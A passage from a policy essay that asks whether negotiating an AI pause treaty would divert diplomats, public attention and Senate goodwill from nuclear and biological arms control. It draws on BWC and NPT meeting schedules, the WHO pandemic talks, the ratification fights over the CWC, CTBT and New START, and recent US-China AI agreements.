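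A new negotiation would affect these countries first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose talks on an AI pause moved as fast as those on the 1992 climate convention, which took six two-week sessions in less than sixteen months. That is about 45 meeting days a year. If each meeting day needs another day of preparation, each delegate would spend 90 days a year on the talks, or about 41% of a diplomat's 220 working days. A country with one disarmament diplomat would lose that share of its capacity for disarmament work, while a country with eight would lose 5% if it sent one and 15% if it sent three. The small country could stay away, but then it would have no part in writing the rules.

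Experience with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is more reassuring. Its critics warned that countries would stop coming to NPT meetings. Hugo and Egeland compared attendance at NPT preparatory meetings at the same stage of successive five-year cycles and found no decline. The meetings drew 111 states in 2018 and 143 in 2019, compared with 108 and 131 five years earlier. Attendance at the BWC's annual meetings also rose slightly, from 116 states in 2015 to 122 in 2018. However, governments negotiated the ban treaty in about four weeks of meetings, far less than a pause would need, and most of the nuclear powers' allies stayed away. Attendance figures also don't measure whether delegates had time to read the documents.

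Attendance at NPT review conferences may have fallen between 2015 and 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states took part in 2026, whereas 163 of the treaty's members had registered for the 2015 conference. The two counts may not be strictly comparable. If attendance did fall, AI treaty negotiations can hardly have caused it, because none were under way. The decline would mean that the NPT's members had less spare capacity even before a pause was on the agenda.

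### The calendar for 2027

The BWC is the older treaty most likely to face a clash. By the start of its August 2026 session, the Working Group had spent 50 working days on the substance of its task and had ten left, five of which it used that month (CBW Events, 2026). The group had hoped to finish in 2025. When it didn't, members added a week in February 2026 to keep the talks moving. Because they had already fixed the number of meeting days for the year, they cut the August session from the expected two weeks to one (CBW Events, 2026).

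The last session opened on 7 December and was due to end on the 11th. Delegates had to agree on recommendations in seven areas, including compliance, national laws, scientific advice, and help for a country under attack. With two three-hour meetings a day, they had 30 hours, or a little over four hours for each area. If 120 delegations each made one three-minute statement, the statements would take six hours.

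Anything the group agreed would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, though members had not yet set dates for it. If the group failed to agree, the conference would have to deal with the unfinished text as well as its regular review of the treaty.

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, two weeks before the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments another deadline. He urged them to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres was not proposing a pause, but in September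 he had said that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem and that slowing AI down would take more than good intentions (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A framework with agreed tests and independent oversight would be a natural place to negotiate a verified pause.

The third column of this calendar is based on who usually attends such meetings. Nobody has chosen delegations for the AI framework.

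| Date | Event | Likely participants |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 December 2026 | Last BWC Working Group session | Disarmament diplomats in Geneva, with a few scientists |
| 14–16 December 2026 | Annual BWC meeting | Mostly the same people |
| May 2027 | World Health Assembly, due to consider part of the Pandemic Agreement | Health ministries and health diplomats in Geneva |
| 2027, dates not set | Tenth BWC Review Conference | Disarmament diplomats and officials from capitals |
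| November 2027 | Guterres's target for an AI framework | Technology and foreign ministries, and UN missions |
| 2028 | First preparatory meeting for the next NPT review | Nuclear diplomats in Vienna and from capitals |

In rich countries, two mostly separate teams could handle the BWC and the AI framework. Technology ministries would probably lead on testing AI models, which a BWC delegate may know nothing about. The teams would overlap when governments discussed inspections, confidentiality and what to do about violations, because disarmament diplomats and foreign ministry lawyers have the most experience with these. In a small mission, the same ambassador would have to supervise both sets of talks.

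The nuclear regime's schedule leaves more time for AI talks. According to Elbahtimy, the next NPT meetings are in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, before the review conference in 2031. A year of intensive AI talks in 2027 would not clash with these, but if the talks overran by a year, as the pandemic negotiations did, they would overlap with the Vienna meeting.

A pause that began with only the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, would at first take up the time of a few senior officials in the two capitals, some of whom would also be needed for nuclear arms talks. Small countries' diplomatic missions would not be affected until the two powers asked all other countries to join. Lindsay Rand, who studies new technologies and nuclear weapons, has warned that AI could divert existing nuclear forums from their own work.

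### AI at the 2026 NPT conference

The NPT review in the spring of 2026 offers some evidence of what happens when AI comes up in a forum created for something else. The first draft of the final document referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to measures to reduce the risks from new technologies, including interference with nuclear command systems. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft dropped both references. It kept only a milder mention of discussions on the risks and benefits of new technologies, and the conference did not adopt that draft.

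Human control had wide support. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network commentary, lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Russia called the reference unnecessary, but *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026) reports that no other country had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

Russia's objection is odd, because its own report to the conference stated that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. All five of the NPT's nuclear powers have made some commitment to human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), but they are not holding talks on how to put it into practice. The APLN commentary suggests that the nuclear powers may want to keep the question as a bargaining chip. A simpler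 explanation is that Russia has long resisted terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

AI does not seem to have taken much time or attention away from the conference. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause of the conference's failure and suggests that some other dispute might have caused it anyway. Flatoff and Kimball report that on the first day the United States led a long objection to Iran's becoming one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Angry exchanges followed over attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian power plant, and American nuclear weapons based in Europe.

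The conference therefore gives little support to the fear that AI crowds out nuclear business. But the AI item was only a sentence or two, on which most governments already agreed. A pause treaty would raise harder questions, such as whether inspectors may enter a weapons laboratory's computing centre. Discussing those questions at an NPT meeting could easily become one more cause of deadlock.

### A test from public health

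Governments recently used many of the same negotiators for two overlapping agreements. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to draft a new agreement on pandemics. In 2022, they set up a group to amend the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and received more than 300 proposed changes. Both texts were due in May 2024.

The two groups had separate officers and drafts, but many countries relied on the same few health officials and Geneva diplomats for both. Small delegations complained about the workload. The groups held some joint sessions, and negotiators had to keep checking whether each topic belonged in one text, the other or both.

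Governments finished the amendments almost on time, on 1 June 2024. They took another year to complete the Pandemic Agreement, and managed it in May 2025 only by postponing one of the hardest parts, an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines that result. The annex was due in May 2026, but they missed that deadline too. A seventh round of talks in July ended without a breakthrough (BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026)). An eighth followed in September (WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026)), and in November governments said they were still committed to finishing by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

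One text was finished and the other was delayed, which at first sight is what the pessimists would predict. The finished amendments changed an existing treaty and had narrower aims, while the delayed agreement was new and broad. By analogy, a pause treaty might be delayed, and the BWC's smaller package might be agreed.

The overlap between the two negotiations cannot explain most of the delay. Work on the amendments ended in June 2024, and the annex was still unfinished more than two years later, even though delegates no longer had to divide their time between the two texts. Rich and poor countries disagreed about what each owed the other, and more diplomats would not have resolved that. The overlap may have delayed the agreement by some months. It also had a benefit, because governments created a single arrangement for coordinating funds for both texts.

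The health talks, like the BWC's, also involve a dispute over access. Some BWC members want easier transfers of biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others defend their right to refuse them. A similar dispute is now appearing in AI. Participants at the Barbados summit called for regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could have basic computing power. A pause treaty that limited chips would have to address that demand, and the diplomats who negotiate access for developing countries as a group might then have to argue for it in the health, BWC and AI talks at the same time.

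The comparison is limited because both health texts were negotiated within the WHO, whose secretariat could schedule meetings so that they did not clash. An AI pause treaty and the BWC would have separate secretariats and probably separate calendars. WHO members had also just lived through a pandemic, and health ministries gave the talks a priority that the BWC has rarely had.

### Does worry about AI displace other worries?

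Public attention may be limited too. Some critics of the campaign to prevent human extinction from AI say it distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and false information. If these critics are right, the campaign could also distract people from nuclear weapons.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first of these claims in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits, then asked them how concerned they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. In every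 experiment, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against that particular kind of distraction. It is less directly relevant to nuclear and biological weapons, because both sets of risks in the experiments came from AI. An alarming headline about AI may make readers more suspicious of the technology in general, which would keep them concerned about its other effects but not about nuclear war. The experiments also measured what people felt shortly after reading a few headlines, while a pause campaign might dominate the news for years.

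Research on the "finite pool of worry" is more relevant here because it compares different dangers. It tests the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about one danger when they worry more about another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* by surveying the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019, before the pandemic, and in June 2020, during it. They found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen, and people rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

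In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) found fewer posts about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found more support for a limit on attention than for a limit on worry. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about the climate as well.

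For treaties, attention probably matters more than worry. A voter who fears nuclear war may never mention it to a politician, and a minister who considers biological weapons a serious danger may have no time to work on them. The studies suggest that most people would still fear these older dangers but would spend less time discussing them because of AI. Climate change also had large organisations and regular news coverage to keep it in view during the pandemic. Nuclear weapons have similar support on a smaller scale, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has very little.

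None of these studies asked about both AI and weapons. A better test would show some people headlines about AI causing human extinction and then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget, or a fixed number of parliamentary hours, among AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The fixed total matters because survey participants can worry about two dangers at once, but an ambassador who attends one meeting has to miss another.

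### Alarm that helps older causes

Alarm about AI may also bring new attention to older dangers. When the BWC session opened on 7 December, UN Secretary-General Guterres told delegates by video that AI and biotechnology were making biological destruction easier to achieve. He urged them to reach agreement that week and to give the new bodies the people and money they needed (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Whether or not AI really increases that danger, concern about it gave him a reason to speak publicly about a convention that rarely makes the news.

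Concern about AI has also drawn attention to nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Nobel laureates met at Castel Gandolfo in Italy to discuss AI and nuclear war. According to the meeting's mission statement, the two could no longer be understood or governed in isolation (quoted in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026)). In November, Guterres warned the Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

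Attention to nuclear weapons tends to go to the risks that involve AI. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions would be worthwhile, but it would not reduce the number of warheads. In the same speech, Guterres repeated a call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which would take more of disarmament diplomats' time. In September he listed the world's "three existential threats" as runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality, leaving out nuclear and biological weapons. One list at a press conference proves little, particularly as he spoke about both kinds of weapon within the next three months, but it does show that AI can take a place that nuclear weapons would once have had.

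COVID-19 killed millions of people and made biological danger familiar to everyone, but the BWC made only small gains afterward, which suggests that fear does not carry over easily to existing treaties. The first review conference after the pandemic began, in late 2022, created the Working Group and added one post to the support unit. This was real progress for a convention that had been stuck for two decades, but most of the new diplomatic effort went into health agreements. Alarm about AI might do somewhat better, since Guterres could point to specific BWC proposals that were nearly ready. It is most likely to help when an older regime already has a draft text under negotiation.

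### Rules that need frequent revision

AI would keep taking up diplomats' time after a pause treaty was signed, because it changes faster than most weapons do. A compute threshold in the treaty would soon go out of date, whereas the NPT has kept the same text since 1968.

The MIRI draft starts monitoring training runs at 10^22 operations and bans them at 10^24. If the number of operations needed for a given capability continued to fall threefold a year, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run of 10^22 operations could then produce what takes 10^24 today, so a developer could reach a banned level of capability without needing permission. To prevent this, governments would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year. The draft's research limits might slow the trend, but someone would have to keep measuring it.

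If a pause treaty required a full diplomatic conference every year, governments would hold five rounds of AI negotiations for each NPT review, and small missions might never catch up. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer takes less work to update because its members can jointly decide to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify a new agreement. A pause treaty could let its technical body propose new thresholds for members to adopt in the same way, and most countries would then need to send experts only when they objected.

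Leaving decisions to technicians would work best for simple numbers. New kinds of chip, or training methods that combine many small computers, could require new definitions and new inspection rights. Governments are less willing to let technicians decide those. The MIRI draft's Executive Council could settle such questions without a large conference, but American and Chinese arms control officials might then have to return to AI every year, including years when they were also needed for a nuclear negotiation.

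## What winning approval for one treaty at home has cost others

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. Presidents usually win over doubtful senators with concessions. A concession made for an AI pause treaty might directly weaken a nuclear or biological weapons agreement, or leave the president with less to offer senators when the next such agreement comes up.

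| Treaty | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | What the president gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 74–26, April 1997 | 29 | 28 conditions, the merger of an arms control agency, votes on two other treaties |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 48–51, October 1999 | 4 | No deal reached |
| New START | 71–26, December 2010 | 13 | About $85 billion for nuclear weapons work, assurances on missile defence |

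### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention should have passed easily. Two Republican presidents, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, had overseen the negotiations, and the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons. The chemical industry, military leaders and 84% of Americans in one poll supported the convention. But President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, did little to get a vote before the Republicans won the Senate in November 1994. Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, then became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, which handles treaties.

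The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations approved the convention anyway in 1996, with seven conditions, according to its *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. That September the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, came out against it, and the White House withdrew it before the full Senate could vote. Hungary then became the 65th country to ratify, so the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States.

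*The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes the bargaining that followed. The deadline made further delay hard for senators to defend, but it also made Clinton more willing to make concessions. Helms refused to release the treaty from his committee. He and the majority leader, Trent Lott, wanted a smaller foreign policy bureaucracy, changes at the UN, and Senate votes on revisions to two other treaties, one on missile defences and one on conventional forces in Europe. They got almost all of this, and the number of conditions rose from seven to 28.

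Many of the conditions were harmless or even useful, but one forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States for analysis. Krepon thought China, Russia and Iran would probably copy it, which would make cheating harder to detect there. White House staff seem to have offered this condition before Republicans insisted on it.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also lost its independence. Congress had created it in 1961 to give one part of the government arms control as its main job. Helms had wanted since 1995 to fold it and two other agencies into the State Department, and Clinton had vetoed a bill that would have closed one of the three. On 17 April 1997 Clinton approved a plan that covered all three, and Senate leaders scheduled the vote on the convention the same day. The agency's director, John Holum, had earlier summed up Helms's offer as "I'll let you have the golden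 egg if you'll let me kill the goose." Clinton denied that the plan and the vote were connected, but the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters that in their place he wouldn't believe it.

The agency closed on 1 April 1999 and its staff moved to the State Department. It had worked on nuclear and biological weapons as well as chemical ones, so getting a chemical treaty approved also deprived those fields of an independent agency. How much they lost is hard to judge, because the expertise did not disappear and an independent agency had not been enough to get the convention approved in Clinton's first term. Holum was then the convention's most senior consistent supporter, and at one crucial meeting with senators he faced Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary who outranked him.

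### Had the fight used up support for the test ban?

Clinton sent the nuclear test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997, five months after it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. That autumn, Parachini (1997) reported in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* that few of the officials, congressional staff and campaigners involved in the chemical weapons fight could imagine another like it soon. Some senior advisers said their senators were unlikely to lead on a treaty like the test ban. The White House was more optimistic and seemed to regard the chemical weapons campaign as practice.

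Helms held the test ban treaty in his committee for two years. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) quotes his demand that Clinton first submit the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the changes to the missile defence treaty. Clinton had promised in 1997 to submit the missile defence changes as part of the deal to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a concession that helped one treaty became an obstacle to the next.

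In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings on the treaty, and one threatened to hold up other business. They did not know that the Republican Jon Kyl had already collected more than the 34 votes needed to block it. At the end of September Lott suddenly offered a quick vote. The Democrats accepted 14 hours of debate and a vote in less than two weeks.

The short timetable mattered because in 1997 months of bargaining had produced conditions that let doubtful Republicans vote yes. The Arms Control Association argues that the 1999 schedule was meant to prevent a repeat. Defenders of the vote disagreed, pointing out in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute that any senator could have objected to the timetable and none did, that committees heard more than 30 witnesses, and that the Senate debated the test ban longer than it had the chemical convention. Once the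 Democrats saw they would lose, 62 senators asked for a postponement. A handful of the treaty's opponents refused, and Lott went ahead with the vote.

The best evidence that the earlier fight hurt the later treaty is its effect on Lott. Conservatives had attacked him fiercely for supporting the chemical convention. One prominent activist wrote that he no longer trusted Lott, and a conservative group handed out badges reading "Lott for Sale". Lott later told Democrats that he would not expose himself to that again. Without that experience, he might have agreed to a delay.

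It explains how senators voted much less well. With 45 Democrats, Clinton needed 22 Republicans. Twenty-nine had voted for the chemical convention, but only four voted for the test ban. Those who changed sides included Richard Lugar, who had done more than almost any other Republican for the chemical convention. But Parachini had noted in 1997 that Lugar and John McCain had already voted four times in the 1990s against ending nuclear tests, so their opposition began before the chemical fight. The test ban also had no recent Republican president behind it, no industry lobbying for it and no fixed date for entry into force. Senators had real doubts about whether the country could maintain its warheads indefinitely without testing them. The House had also impeached Clinton by then and the Senate had acquitted him, and many Republicans did not want to give him a victory.

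The test ban would probably have struggled even if the chemical convention had passed without a quarrel. But the quarrel made Lott less willing to rescue the test ban, and the ban's opponents learned from it how to prevent a deal. The agency's closure may also have hurt. Kimball blames the White House for failing to appoint anyone to coordinate a campaign, but nobody can show that an independent agency would have coordinated one.

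Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on the committee, overstated the danger when he warned just before the vote that defeat would mean the end of arms control (the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999)). In March 2003 the Senate approved a treaty on strategic warheads by 95 votes to none. Biden was right to worry about the missile defence treaty, from which President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, but Bush would probably have withdrawn even if the Senate had approved the test ban.

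### New START and the ratification premium

The 2003 treaty and New START both limited deployed American and Russian warheads without requiring either country to destroy them. Yet Bush won Senate approval for the first without a vote against it, while President Barack Obama had to work for most of 2010 to win approval for the second. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, attribute the difference to which president was seeking approval.

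There is an old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a hawk can make peace with an enemy because nobody suspects a hawk of weakness. Kreps and her co-authors think doves can do it too, but have to pay more. In their model a politician judges military spending by

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

Here *m* is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, and *f* is the share the rival spends on its own. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, and *g* is how much the politician cares about that, which is high for hawks. *U* is largest when *m* = √(*gf*) − *f*.

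A example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for doves. Suppose the rival spends 10% of its resources on its forces and the home country spends 20%. A dove with *g* = 0.4 would like to spend only 10%, whether or not the rival disarms. A hawk with *g* = 0.9 is content with 20% and would cut to about 16% only if the rival halved its spending. Senators can therefore infer from the hawk's signature on a treaty that the rival is expected to comply, but they learn nothing about this from the dove's, because the dove wanted to cut anyway.

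A dovish president therefore needs a well-informed and fairly hawkish senator to vouch for the treaty, and that senator can demand concessions in return. The endorsement still gives other senators some evidence that the treaty is safe, because they can see how much the president conceded, and a hawk who knew the treaty was unsafe would demand more. Kreps and colleagues expect the concessions to be mostly military spending that the treaty does not cover, since a senator who accepted something unrelated to national security could hardly claim to be protecting it.

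The evidence comes from two pairs of treaties. In 1972 Richard Nixon won approval for the treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and promised new submarines and bombers that his administration wanted anyway. In 1979 Jimmy Carter, seeking approval for the next strategic arms treaty, needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, who asked for defence spending to rise by 4 to 5% a year above inflation. Carter had planned 3% and had raised that to about 4% when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and he gave up on the treaty.

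The second pair ends with New START. Obama promised $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex when he submitted the treaty in May 2010. He added about $4 billion in November, after Republicans had gained seats in the midterm elections, and assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defences. Kyl, the senator he had courted hardest, still refused to support the treaty, but Bob Corker, another conservative, agreed to support it with the same package in place. New START has since expired, but the arsenal modernisation that Obama backed to win its approval continues.

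Obama had also promised in 2009 to seek approval of the test ban. He never asked the Senate for a vote on it, and in 2016 settled for a Security Council resolution urging countries to ratify and not to test. The 2010 election may explain this more than any loss of support over New START. From January 2011 Democrats and their allies held 53 seats, so a treaty needed 14 Republican votes if every senator voted. New START had attracted 13, and three of those Republicans had just left the Senate.

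The money might even have helped the test ban, because well-funded laboratories can better maintain warheads without test explosions, but it did not satisfy Kyl. *Senator Kyl and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, by the London think tank BASIC, reports that he and his ally Richard Perle saw the weapons complex's weakness as mostly a funding problem, but also objected that the treaty would forbid tests of new designs.

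There are only four cases, and the paired treaties differed in more than the president's reputation. New START, for instance, had a new inspection system for senators to examine, and it came after Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish a hawk from a senator who simply wants the president to fail. The model also takes the foreign government's offer as fixed. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models the bargaining differently and finds that hawks sometimes turn down agreements that would benefit both countries, because they expect better terms after an election.

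The chemical convention, which is not one of the four cases, fits the theory only partly. Clinton did make concessions to win support, but much of what he conceded was bureaucratic reform rather than weapons. Under the theory, winning support for limits on one weapon may mean accepting more of another. That is a more direct harm than making the next treaty less likely to pass, which the theory does not predict.

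### Would an AI agreement cost as much?

A president might avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally but does not go to the Senate as a treaty. Nixon did this in 1972 with a five-year limit on missiles, which both houses of Congress approved by majority vote. A political commitment, which has no legal force, needs no vote at all. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents to use these routes more often as the parties grow further apart.

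Avoiding a Senate treaty vote would help a pause on the MIRI model less than it might seem, because Washington would still need a law to stop private companies from training models and to let foreign inspectors into their buildings. Ordinary bills have usually needed 60 senators to end debate, plus a majority in the House, so the president would need seven fewer senators than for a treaty but would also have to win over the House. The 1961 law that created the arms control agency also bars the government from agreeing to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with approval from Congress, though it is an open question whether frontier AI counts as an armament. A political commitment would be easier to make, but the next president could drop it in a day.

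The coalitions would also differ. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby on nuclear arms control, whereas many lobby on trade, which increases the number of people a president has to satisfy. An AI pause would be more like trade, because chip makers, cloud companies and states with large data centres would all have something to lose. They would want concessions such as tax relief or export licences in return, which would barely affect the nuclear and biological regimes. The companies could also be allies. Senators listened in 1997 when chemical manufacturers supported inspections of their own plants, and some AI executives have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But AI firms would have to give up their next product, which is a bigger sacrifice than the paperwork and visits the chemical firms accepted.

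Senators who worry about military strength are the bigger danger to the older regimes. If they thought a pause would cost the United States an advantage over China, they might ask for more missile defences or more deployed warheads in return. With New START gone, no treaty limits how many warheads a president could promise them. A president known for wanting to beat China in AI could probably win their votes by promising less, for the same reason Nixon could.

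Conditions on inspections could also spread from one treaty to another. One of the 28 conditions the Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 requires a criminal search warrant for some surprise inspections in the United States. Senators would probably want something similar before letting inspectors into a data centre at 24 hours' notice, and other governments could then demand the same protection for their laboratories.

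For now, an AI treaty would push little aside in the Senate. The test ban treaty is still with the Foreign Relations Committee, but nobody is pressing for a vote, and New START has no successor. BWC members could create the bodies they are discussing without new Senate approval, although Congress would have to fund the American share. A new nuclear treaty or a BWC inspection protocol would be more likely to be pushed aside, especially if it reached the committee within a year or two of a hard fight over AI.

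A victory could also make later ones easier. The coalition of more than 20 groups that campaigned for the chemical convention grew out of earlier campaigns for the NPT and the test ban, so organisers and contacts carry over. Krepon and colleagues point out that the Senate unanimously approved the revised treaty on conventional forces in Europe two weeks after the chemical vote. But that treaty suited the United States so well that hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it, and the experienced campaigners still lost on the test ban.

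### Approval in China and elsewhere

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. It does not normally defy the Communist Party's leaders, so any bargaining happens earlier and in private, among those leaders, the ministries and the armed forces. Outsiders therefore know very little about what a Chinese leader would have to concede at home for an AI pause, or whether the nuclear forces would get something in return.

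Russia's parliament votes on treaties and has sometimes delayed them, particularly in the 1990s, but it now rarely resists the president. In Britain the government can ratify a treaty unless the House of Commons objects within 21 sitting days.

Whether one country ratifies a treaty also depends on what other countries do. After the Senate rejected the test ban, Russia and China promised to speed up their own ratification, according to Cirincione (1999). Russia ratified in 2000, then withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. China signed the treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it. If an AI treaty stalled in the Senate, China would have a similar reason to wait.

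## Bargaining between the nuclear powers

The United States and China would have to agree on an AI pause before any legislature could vote on it, and both would also have nuclear issues to settle with each other and with Russia. Talks on AI might make those issues easier to settle, or they might give each government another concession to demand before settling them.

### Two arguments about AI in nuclear diplomacy

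In its "piggyback" argument, Perry World House thinks that governments might agree more easily on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear questions. It argues that Cold War arms control may not suit three nuclear powers, that the disputes that could start a nuclear war look too hard to settle, and that polarised domestic politics could block a treaty or stop a government from carrying it out. Worry about AI, however, has already led to modest progress on nuclear risks outside the usual arms control channels.

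It also answers two objections. The first is that AI changes quickly, but armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, and an agreement only has to keep up with them. The second is that private companies build most AI, but this means that some testing standards are already public, so governments can refer to them without exposing classified programmes. Both answers are reasonable for military AI but much weaker for a pause. A pause would have to keep up with the companies' own research, and its inspectors would need to see things the companies don't publish.

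Two years earlier, Lindsay Rand had reached a more pessimistic view in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (2024). Rand was responding to a July 2024 meeting in Geneva to prepare for the NPT review, where delegates who disagreed about much else seemed to agree that they should talk more about AI. Some hoped the subject would revive nuclear diplomacy. Rand argued that official nuclear forums were already struggling, so a complicated new subject could take time from urgent old ones. Rand warned that governments could then tie AI to their existing disputes, and that vague talk about a revolutionary technology could make them more afraid of falling behind, which would feed an arms race.

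Rand gives an example of how governments might link AI limits to missile cuts. A country that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack wants to make decisions faster, perhaps with AI. It might refuse to discuss AI in its nuclear command system unless its rival first cut the missiles that threaten it. The rival would probably say no, leaving them with neither an AI safeguard nor a missile agreement.

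The Rand article recommends discussing the subject in a separate forum, with technical experts and narrow topics such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification. Diplomats could later bring the results into nuclear meetings. Perry World House could accept most of that, and its main disagreement with Rand is over why governments are enthusiastic about AI talks. Nuclear diplomacy may benefit if governments are ready to accept limits on AI, but it has little to gain if they favour these talks because talking is easier than giving up missiles.

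### What the United States and China have agreed

In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence for the piggyback argument, because the two presidents reached the agreement while the arms control talks were suspended. But the talks did not restart, and the agreement required little of either government because neither was planning to let a machine launch its missiles.

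The next steps came in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared for the summit at a bank's offices in New York (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The AI discussions took place during consultations on economic and trade issues (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

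Both governments expected the next session in November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the session would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

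Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 statement but is less precise. In the same interview, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" operations, a difference that could include most of an army's daily activity. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

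| Meeting | On AI | On the participants' own nuclear arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | No limits, and arms control talks stayed suspended |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Nothing announced |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans to take part in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Nothing announced |
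| Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen, the same day | Nothing in the declaration | Talk of reductions, and a promised dialogue on nuclear risks |

None of these agreements is strictly a step towards a pause. Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidents. They do not slow AI development, and nobody checks compliance. Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, and in Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

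### Did AI open the subject of arsenals?

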